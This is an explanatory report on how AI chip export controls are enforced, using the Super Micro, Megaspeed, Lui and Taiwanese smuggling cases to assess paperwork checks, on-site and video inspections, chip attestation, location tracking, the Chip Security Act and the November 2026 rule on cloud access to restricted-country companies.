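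A customs officer with only the filings would have seen a Colorado company sending cheap parts to Canada. Even the blank classification is common for ordinary goods. The first real problem is the bill of lading, which covered three pallets with 23 "adapter groups". The affidavit doesn't match the bill to a particular filing. If it belongs to one of the Toronto filings, the destinations conflict. If it doesn't, the pallets apparently left without a matching filing. Either way, the shipping company would have to explain the discrepancy, and its explanation would lead to whoever gave it instructions.

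The value of the goods would have been another check. Agents expected 40 pallets at the New Jersey warehouse and seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. If all 40 had arrived, that would be about $750,000 a pallet, far more than ordinary adapters are likely to cost. A truthful value in the export filing would have looked too high for the goods described, and a low value would have conflicted with the suppliers' invoices.

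The government already had the "adapter" filings, which began on 12 March. The agents acted in May, after receiving information about the pallets. The logistics company running the warehouse had delivery orders that gave the pallets' number, weight and dimensions but not their contents. Its representative had taken photographs while the so-called engineers opened the boxes. When an undercover agent visited two days later, a worker said they were changing the labels for "export purposes".

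### The Taiwanese case: servers that were never meant to leave

Taiwanese prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger's end-user documents falsely gave a rented facility in Taiwan as the location of the 130 servers it bought from Super Micro (The Straits Times, *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the facility's operator, Chief Telecom, lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. Prosecutors have also charged a Chief Telecom project manager, who allegedly helped make it appear that Flying Tiger had leased enough space, so a letter from the site might have been false too.

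Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* lists 40 for one Chinese buyer and 34 for another. The two accounts are consistent if the first buyer received the 16 servers sent directly and 24 sent through Indonesia, and the second received the other 26 sent through Indonesia and the eight sent through Japan and Hong Kong.

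The value of the 74 servers is less certain. In May 2026 prosecutors valued them at about $312,500 each, which comes to about $23 million, but press reports in August gave a figure of nearly $40 million. The head of Flying Tiger, who was still wanted when prosecutors announced the charges, allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the resales.

The scheme came to light when Flying Tiger tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan. Customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the shipment. Reuters' account in The Straits Times doesn't describe the irregularities. Prosecutors had said in May that the suspects falsified the name of the goods and the destination on their export declaration, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*.

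The servers were supposed to stay in Taiwan, so any export declaration for them, whatever destination it gave, would have exposed the scheme if someone had compared it with the end-user documents. But Super Micro had the end-user documents and customs had the declarations, and neither had a routine reason to ask for the other's. A shared list of serial numbers for servers that must not leave Taiwan would have closed this gap, at least until the smugglers began changing the numbers.

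Prosecutors charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, and a ninth over money allegedly taken from the distributor Albatron. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager. The charges concern false papers and disloyalty to employers, while Washington is concerned about the export itself. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

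### The Lui indictment: a packing list that may have been accurate

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The charges are smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. They carry a combined maximum sentence of 50 years, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. No court has ruled on the charges.

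The papers for an order may reveal little about where the goods will go. In January 2024 Lui allegedly emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. The email included a compliance form showing that the company understood it could not send them to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Lui then ordered 27 of the servers, with H100 chips, from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or $282,000 each.

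The packing list showed the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If both records are right, the packing list was accurate, because the quantity matched the order and the servers did go to Kuala Lumpur. The false document was the one that named the end user, and no American export filing would have covered the shipment from Malaysia to China.

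The payments should have raised questions earlier. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, enough to buy more than 600 servers at the price of the January order. Shipping companies rarely buy data centre equipment for themselves. But the American manufacturers would have seen only the payments from Earthmade, a domestic computer dealer with an ordinary reason to buy servers. Earthmade's bank saw the Malaysian transfers but had no end-user statement to compare them with.

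### The Megaspeed affair in its records

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is accused of routing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies and denies wrongdoing. The Korea Times reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation. Several of the conflicting records and statements in the case come from Nvidia.

Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, which gave it priority access to new products. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list after the Commerce Department asked whether a Megaspeed executive had violated export controls, according to GZERO Media. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that month and that the ban still applies. Yet Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). This could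 be an oversight, since different departments may manage the partner programme and the no-sell list. Either way, a server builder that looked up Megaspeed's partner status would have seen no sign of the ban.

The import records are harder to explain. In November 2025, five months into the ban, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Stanciuc summarises. The country's trade records put their value at about $787 million. Nvidia's spokesman said that the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. The quantity makes replacements an unlikely explanation. If Megaspeed had to replace one chip in 20, it would need a stock of about 350,000 chips to use up 17,544 spares. The price also looks like that of complete systems:

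$787 million ÷ 17,544 ≈ $44,900 per chip

The equipment is also unlikely to be old stock that arrived late, because cloud companies received the first GB300 systems only in July 2025. A server builder could have accepted the order before the ban and delivered it afterwards, or a builder or distributor might not have known about the ban. Either would mean that Nvidia's no-sell list did not reliably bind the companies that sell its chips. The trade records are themselves documents based on what the importer declared, so they could be wrong. But Megaspeed had no obvious reason to invent $787 million of imports, so the records are stronger evidence than a declaration that benefits the company making it.

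Bloomberg found that Nvidia had also undercounted, by 50,000, the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed when it reported the figure to US officials. Nvidia doesn't make these sales itself, so it has to add up its partners' reports, and one incomplete report could cause an error. Such a large gap still matters because nobody can verify the location of chips that aren't on the list.

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but didn't say how many chips it found. It also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. The operators' answers are useful because operators know who rents their space and have no obvious reason to hide a lawful tenant.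 But an operator worried about the investigation might want to distance itself from Megaspeed, so a lease or an access log would be better evidence than a statement to a reporter.

Nvidia has also given different accounts of its break with Megaspeed. In November 2025 it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. In about August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around one of Megaspeed's executives. Both statements can be true if Nvidia imposed the ban voluntarily in June 2025. A dated copy of the no-sell order, with a list of the builders and distributors that received it, would settle much of this.

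Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for suspected false declarations about its server purchases, and is also examining whether servers that went to Malaysia were later sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them. Its investigators can pursue false declarations under Singapore's own law. The chips never entered Singapore, but that doesn't prove anyone lied, since a company may buy goods in one country for delivery to another. The investigators need to find out what Megaspeed told its suppliers about the end user and the destination, and compare that with Malaysian import and export records.

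In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to its trade blacklist. By then, some of Megaspeed's servers had allegedly reached a technology company in Shanghai. Loan filings there provided evidence that was missing from the shipping papers. The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia's ban and a year after the $787 million of imports. In the meantime, only Nvidia's list might have stopped a supplier from selling to the Malaysian subsidiary.

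## Confirming that the chips are where the papers say

Comparing records can show that a server probably left its approved address, but finding out where it is now requires checking the machine itself. An inspector can visit the data centre, watch it over live video, order the owner to send back particular chips, or measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

In their September 2026 study, Avellar and Grunewald rate each of these methods by how reliably it would catch state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers that supply forbidden buyers. "High" means that all three would find the method hard to evade, and "medium" means that a sophisticated one could evade it. The ratings are their judgement, not test results.

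| Method | Who can do it | Cost | Access it needs | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | BIS, the seller or an accredited auditor | Travel and staff time for every visit | Entry to the building, inventory records | High |
| Live video | BIS or an accredited auditor | Lower than a visit | Fixed cameras, or staff who carry one | Medium |
| Return of named chips | BIS or an accredited auditor, with a US embassy or consulate to receive the chips | Shipping, plus storage and trained staff at each receiving post | The chip itself for a few days | High |
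| Signal delay | The chip designer builds it; owners or exporters run it when BIS asks | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | A network connection to the chip | High |

No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so for now the inspecting falls to BIS and to the companies that sold the chips.

### Visiting the data centre

Before a visit, the operator sends the inspector the export licence, the end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs that show when the chips arrived. It also names the staff who will show the inspector around, so the inspector can check their identities at the door. On site, the inspector reads a sample of serial numbers, compares them with the list and takes photographs that record the time and place. The inspector notes any discrepancy and the operator's explanation in the report.

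The inspector needs a list of the site's chips that the operator did not write alone. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these are totals of past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either, although foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep logs and report twice a year. Even without a list, a visit can be useful. An inspector who expects thousands of servers and finds a room with space for fifty has good reason to open an investigation.

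Nobody has to check every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 10 percent of its chips, and the inspector draws 30 serial numbers at random. Each draw has a 90 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance of meeting at least one gap is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96, or 96 percent

The number of draws an inspector needs depends heavily on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. Thirty draws work about as well for 46,000 chips, roughly what OBON's purchases would have contained at the prices estimated earlier, as for 1,000. If only 1 percent of the chips are gone, 30 draws have a 26 percent chance of finding a gap, and the inspector would need about 300 draws to raise that chance to 95 percent.

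The inspector also has to draw each chip separately. Checking all eight chips in each of four servers is quicker, but if the operator sold whole servers, those 32 serial numbers amount to a sample of four, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34 percent. The list the inspector draws from has to be complete, too. An inspector using Nvidia's original count of Megaspeed's chips could not have picked any of the 50,000 it left out.

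Sellers that do their own inspections have an interest in the result. In the Taiwanese case, company staff had to check the client's site if an order exceeded eight high-end servers, according to the Associated Press account of the prosecutors' document. Flying Tiger ordered 130, and an Nvidia manager allegedly reported a completed inspection of a site that could not have run them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Nvidia examined all of Megaspeed's facilities and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026). Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit the data centres again, but in November 2026 it would not say whether it had. A count also shows only how many machines are present, not whether they are the right ones.

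### Replicas in the warehouse

The sampling calculation assumes that an inspector can tell when a sampled chip is missing. Prosecutors in New York say that the missing servers in the Super Micro case did not look missing.

The indictment of three people, filed on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later, concerns a Southeast Asian buyer referred to as "Company-1", which Bloomberg identified as OBON. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the servers were often assembled in the United States and shipped to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1, where a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

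As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which works from the indictment, lists how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. Two of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, are accused of taking steps to have the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

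The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and some of those were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the inspection, the third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Engadget reports that the stickers came from genuine products. One of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection, according to the indictment as Avellar and Grunewald cite it.

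If the allegations are true, an inspector could have sampled 30 serial numbers, or 3,000, and found every one in place. The 96 percent chance of detection falls to zero when each missing server has a substitute that carries its serial number sticker.

The $2.5 billion usually given as the size of the scheme is roughly what Company-1 paid for all its servers in 2024 and 2025. That total includes at least $510 million of American-assembled servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The Department does not give a total for diverted servers over the two years, so $2.5 billion is best read as a ceiling. Company-1 spent an average of about $24 million a week on servers, but those allegedly diverted that spring were worth about $170 million a week. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in mid-May, which would have given a smuggler a reason to hurry, although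 the Department does not make the connection.

Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company and that its documents might matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

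Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has not appeared in court. A jury has yet to decide the case against Liaw.

Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim. In August a board-led investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. In 2024, when the scheme was already running, an internal review of 11 export transactions also found no sign that anyone at the company knew of diversion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

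### Checking the chip instead of the sticker

Someone can move a sticker with a hair dryer, and smugglers have changed the serial number that a server's operating system reports. An advanced AI chip has a better form of identification, its own secret cryptographic key inside the hardware. In a process called attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica cannot answer because it has no key, and a recorded answer is useless because the next random number will be different.

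Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screening, then confirming some of them by attestation with the chips switched on. They concede that this takes more time and money. They also want inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

Attestation could still fail if a dummy server passed the inspector's random number over the internet to the real chip in China and relayed the answer back. The inspector can guard against this by cutting the server's outside connections or by timing the answer, since a signal takes much longer to travel to Shenzhen and back than across the room.

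The other difficulty is electricity. A boxed server cannot respond to queries, and an ordinary warehouse may not have the power to run it. The inspector should therefore choose a few machines at random and have them unpacked and started somewhere with suitable power.

### Watching by video

One form of video inspection uses fixed cameras, which let the auditor look in at any time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to help check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In a data centre, each camera would have a certificate in its hardware to show which device the pictures come from, and would be in view of another camera. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that a forger would have to fool two systems at once.

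Where fixed cameras aren't feasible, an employee walks through the data centre with a camera while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to show a certain rack, open a server, or hold up a code issued a moment earlier. Unpredictable instructions rule out a video recorded in advance and make it harder to fake footage with AI during the call, though the tools for doing that are improving.

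A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but gives the auditor less evidence. A replica with a genuine sticker looks as convincing on a screen as in a warehouse, and over video the auditor cannot touch it. "Medium" seems a fair rating for video, or a generous one if nobody runs an attestation during the call.

In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department's pictures of Sun and the broker preparing the replicas came from surveillance cameras. A visitor on the day of the inspection would have seen only the finished display. Fixed cameras that run between inspections could catch that kind of preparation, provided that someone outside the company can see the recordings.

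Visits and cameras reveal little about undeclared sites. The IAEA once relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It now also considers other information about a country. A chip inspector who visits only the addresses on end-user statements could similarly miss chips held elsewhere.

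### Asking for a chip back

BIS could check some chips without sending an inspector by drawing serial numbers at random and ordering the owner to ship those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner would have to use an established courier such as DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Staff would check that the chip is genuine and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an inspection. BIS would need a national registry of chips and their owners, and the receiving posts would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

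A replica in a warehouse would not pass this check, because the owner has to present the actual chip. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the owner has to persuade the buyer to take it out of a working server, get it through customs and hand it to a courier in Johor within a day or two. That might be possible for one chip in hand luggage, but hardly for 30. The method also works for servers still in their boxes.

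Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, who already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. A request for 30, enough to give the 96 percent chance calculated above, would more than triple the number this owner has to remove. For an owner of 100,000, who would replace about 450 a year, the same request would hardly matter. The burden would therefore fall mainly on small data centres, unless BIS lent them spare chips, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS does not yet use return requests, so their "high" rating is based only on argument.

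### Timing a chip's reply

Attestation can also work from a distance. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the distance to the chip is at most half of that:

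5 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

A circle of that radius around a landmark in Singapore includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one, taking 30 milliseconds for example, could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a busy or roundabout connection. The time limit has to be tighter close to China. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the mainland city of Fuzhou, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 2.5 milliseconds. This leaves less room for ordinary network delays, so honest owners would fail the check more often unless there were landmarks close to them.

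Smugglers can lengthen the delay by sending the signal on a detour. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they can also shorten it with private fibre and fast links, so that a chip appears to be somewhere else. This would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but much less well against a strict limit, because a signal cannot travel faster than light. Even a radio link at the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, would extend the 5-millisecond circle only to 750 kilometres. A more serious danger is an attacker who takes over a landmark server and fakes the timings.

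The landmark network would cost at most $12.5 million a year, about what Nvidia earned in revenue every half hour in its last fiscal year. Developers have already built a rudimentary version that works on the H100. This shows that the chip can respond, but it is little evidence of how well the system would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

A chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply, so delay checks can't locate it during shipping or storage. Servers that go straight from the supplier to China, as 16 of Flying Tiger's allegedly did, would never report. A missing report could be informative if someone knew which chips should have reported and by when, but a server still in its box wouldn't report either. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose running delay checks continuously, adding video when something looks wrong, and visiting only when exports are high-risk or still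 unexplained.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that helps customers manage their data centres and can estimate which country a chip is running in. It bases the estimate on the delay in messages between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. By default, the software did not require customers to share the location with Nvidia or the US government. A spokesman said that regulators who wanted the data would contact the users directly, according to Infobae.

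Nvidia made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to an online service run by Nvidia. The tool works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. However, it offers cryptographic attestation, the check that a replica cannot pass, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It therefore lacks that check for the kinds of chip in the Texas smuggling case and the Lui indictment.

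Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026 it told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol their chips to be official Nvidia partners, which get preferential access to new chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It will also continue physical checks after delivery. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

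Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The US government approved the sale of nearly nine times as many to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a trading firm like Flying Tiger, which claimed it would use its servers itself, would not have to install the software. Nvidia could cut off a neocloud that refused, but $787 million of its chips reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary five months after Nvidia imposed such a ban.

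### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia resisted a legal requirement for such tracking. It and other companies in an industry group argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible, Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible now that Nvidia requires its own customers to use a tracking tool, which it promoted as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December. The objection that tracking is untested still has some force, since nobody has published a test of the tool against people trying to cheat it.

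As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad. It doesn't specify a method, but asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted (quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Exporters would have to tell BIS about violations, such as someone disabling the tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also require chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

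The Act is not yet law, but its chances are good. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, though the administration can still press for changes. According to Eastland, the Act would now require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory that can prevent diversion. The second option could be much weaker, depending on what the Commerce Department accepts. An inventory list that the owner fills in would have satisfied the August 2025 audit in the Super Micro case.

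If the 180-day deadline survives and the President signs the bill in December, the Commerce Department would have to act by about June 2027. A law would apply to other chip designers as well as Nvidia, whether or not the buyer is a neocloud. But under the 2025 wording, the duty arises when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not cover chips already in foreign data centres as long as their user and use stayed the same.

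### A chip in the right place

A location check can show only whether a particular chip was in a certain area at the time of the check, not who is using it. The Johor server from the first example would pass every such check while the software firm in Shenzhen was logged in. Indosat's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would also pass, even though INF Tech had arranged to use them.

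## Finding out who rents the computing power

To find out who is logged in to the Johor server, an investigator has to ask the companies that sell access to it. Several companies are often involved, and each knows something different about the user.

### Landlords, operators, cloud providers and resellers

The landlord owns the building and supplies space, power and cooling. The operator runs the servers inside it and usually owns them. The cloud provider rents out the servers' computing time and keeps the customer accounts. A reseller rents chips in bulk from the cloud provider and rents them to its own customers.

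One company can do several of these jobs. A large American cloud company often owns the building and the servers and runs the accounts, while a neocloud may lease a hall and fill it with its own machines. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that, in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS redesigned its approval scheme for data centres to reflect that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the servers, secure the network and use the computing power.

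Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 800 H100 chips from a cloud provider in Johor on behalf of a Chinese games company. The landlord leases the hall to the cloud provider and meters its electricity. The 100 servers can draw about a megawatt, so the landlord knows the cloud provider runs a lot of powerful equipment. The landlord may also know which telecoms companies have laid cables into the hall, but has probably never heard of the reseller or the games company.

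The operator knows which servers it has assigned to which account. It can monitor each machine's temperature, power draw and faults, and how much data moves between machines and out of the building. The cloud provider has the contract, the customer's registration papers, the payments and the network addresses from which users log in. It also counts the chip-hours it bills for (one chip for one hour). But the contract and payments are in the name of the Singapore reseller, and only the reseller has negotiated with the games company.

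| Evidence | Landlord | Operator | Cloud provider | Reseller of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | With the operator | With the landlord and the cloud provider | With direct customers, including resellers | With its own customers |
| Payments | Rent and electricity | Fees from the cloud provider | Bills to direct customers | Bills to its own customers |
| Login locations | No | If it runs the network | Yes | If users log in through its system |
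| Chip-hours | No | By server | By account | By customer |
| Power draw | By hall or rack | By server | If the operator shares it | No |
| Network traffic | No | Volume and next destination | Volume for each account | Seldom |

Login locations don't reliably show whether the rules apply to a customer, because the rules depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Staff at a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary log in from Singapore, and an engineer in Shenzhen can route a connection through Singapore in minutes. An employee of a Malaysian company may also log in from a hotel in Shanghai. If a Malaysian customer's account receives most of its logins from Shenzhen during Chinese office hours, the provider has good reason to ask who is using it, but the provider learns very little from an absence of such logins.

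### What an operator can infer about the work

A cloud provider usually knows who pays for a chip but not what the chip is calculating. Customers upload their own programs, often in encrypted form, and many rent "bare metal", which means whole machines where they install their own operating system. The provider then has no account on the machine. Where the provider controls the underlying system, it could in principle inspect the customer's memory, but its contracts normally forbid this and few customers would stay if it did. Some chips, including the H100 and its successors, also offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data while the chip works on it so that even the operator cannot read it.

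Even reading the program might not show what it is for. A translation model and a model that picks targets in satellite images both work mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. They differ in their training data and in how the customer uses the finished model, possibly in another country.

The outward pattern of a job is easier to observe. A customer that rents eight chips for an afternoon is probably testing something or adapting a small model. Training a large model keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks. The chips exchange results after each step, so traffic between the servers is heavy and the group's power draw rises and falls together, while traffic to the outside world is light. In a service that answers users' questions, the servers work more or less independently, data flows in and out all day, and demand drops when users are asleep.

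The number format a chip uses can also help identify the work it is doing. Traditional physical simulations, including those used in weapons design, often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. Nvidia's monitoring software can report how much of the time a chip spends on 64-bit arithmetic, if the operator has access to the machine. A lot of 64-bit work on chips that a customer rented to train a chatbot would be odd, though it could still be weather forecasting rather than weapons design.

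A customer that wants to hide a training run can break it into smaller jobs, run filler calculations to smooth the power draw, or slow it down, all of which takes extra money and time. Job patterns are therefore fairly good evidence about customers who have no reason to hide, and they give the provider something to ask the others about.

### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

Most writing from before November 2026 treated rented access as outside the export rules, and is now out of date on that point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called it a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies. In a study published in August and September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that cloud providers might need to check their customers' lines of business if BIS ever regulated cloud access.

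The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The section covers data centres in any foreign country, unlike the rule's separate licence requirement for five named countries. WilmerHale points out that the section has no exception for data centres run by American companies. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

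BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review did. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and a GB200 rack, which holds 72 B200 chips, has 2,592,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold

4 × 2,592,000 = 10,368,000, and 5 × 2,592,000 = 12,960,000, so five GB200 racks exceed it

The newer the chip, the fewer a customer can rent before reaching the threshold. It takes 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, at 54,000 TPP each. The threshold is less than half the yearly licence-free allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, though that allowance applied to purchases rather than access.

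Only capacity available to companies from restricted countries counts toward the threshold. A data centre with 20,000 H100s stays below it if Chinese companies can use only 700 of them. The operator therefore has to know how much capacity each customer can use, which may be more than the customer uses on an average day.

Capacity in linked data centres counts together. These are sites that physical or digital networks connect so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Suppose a Chinese company can use 500 H100s in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Jakarta:

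500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600

7,916,000 + 4,749,600 = 12,665,600

Neither site exceeds the threshold by itself, but together they do. If the provider ran the two sites as separate systems, the customer would still have the same 800 chips, but each site's total would be counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country customers. Doing so could simplify honest record-keeping, but it could also help a provider stay under the threshold on paper.

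It is less certain whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve this. If two unrelated Beijing firms rent 400 H100s each, the total is 12,665,600 TPP, but each firm has only half of that. The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which favours adding them up. A cautious operator would do so until BIS says otherwise.

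### Customers behind customers

Section 744.24 covers access "to or for" restricted-country companies, so it can apply even when no such company has an account. BIS gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for such a company, helps train them, or supplies it with models. The games company's order through the Singapore reseller is a simpler case because the games company uses the chips itself.

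Taken literally, the part about supplying models might cover a Malaysian start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a customer-service model and later sells the model to a retailer in Shanghai. BIS may not intend this, but to rule out such a case, the cloud provider would have to check whom the start-up sells to as well as who owns it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects providers to need new clauses in their contracts, and their customers to need similar clauses with their own customers.

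The rule makes the exporter responsible for collecting some of this information. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a server seller has to obtain records of the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give them to BIS. The records must show whether restricted-country persons own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight notes that this goes further than checking where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an earlier plan for checks by cloud providers, would have counted anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had substantial control over it. The law firms' summaries of the new rule give no minimum stake, so a provider has to decide what to do about a start-up with a small Chinese investor.

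If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, that is a red flag. Unless the exporter resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. Exporters therefore have less reason to avoid asking, because missing information now counts against them.

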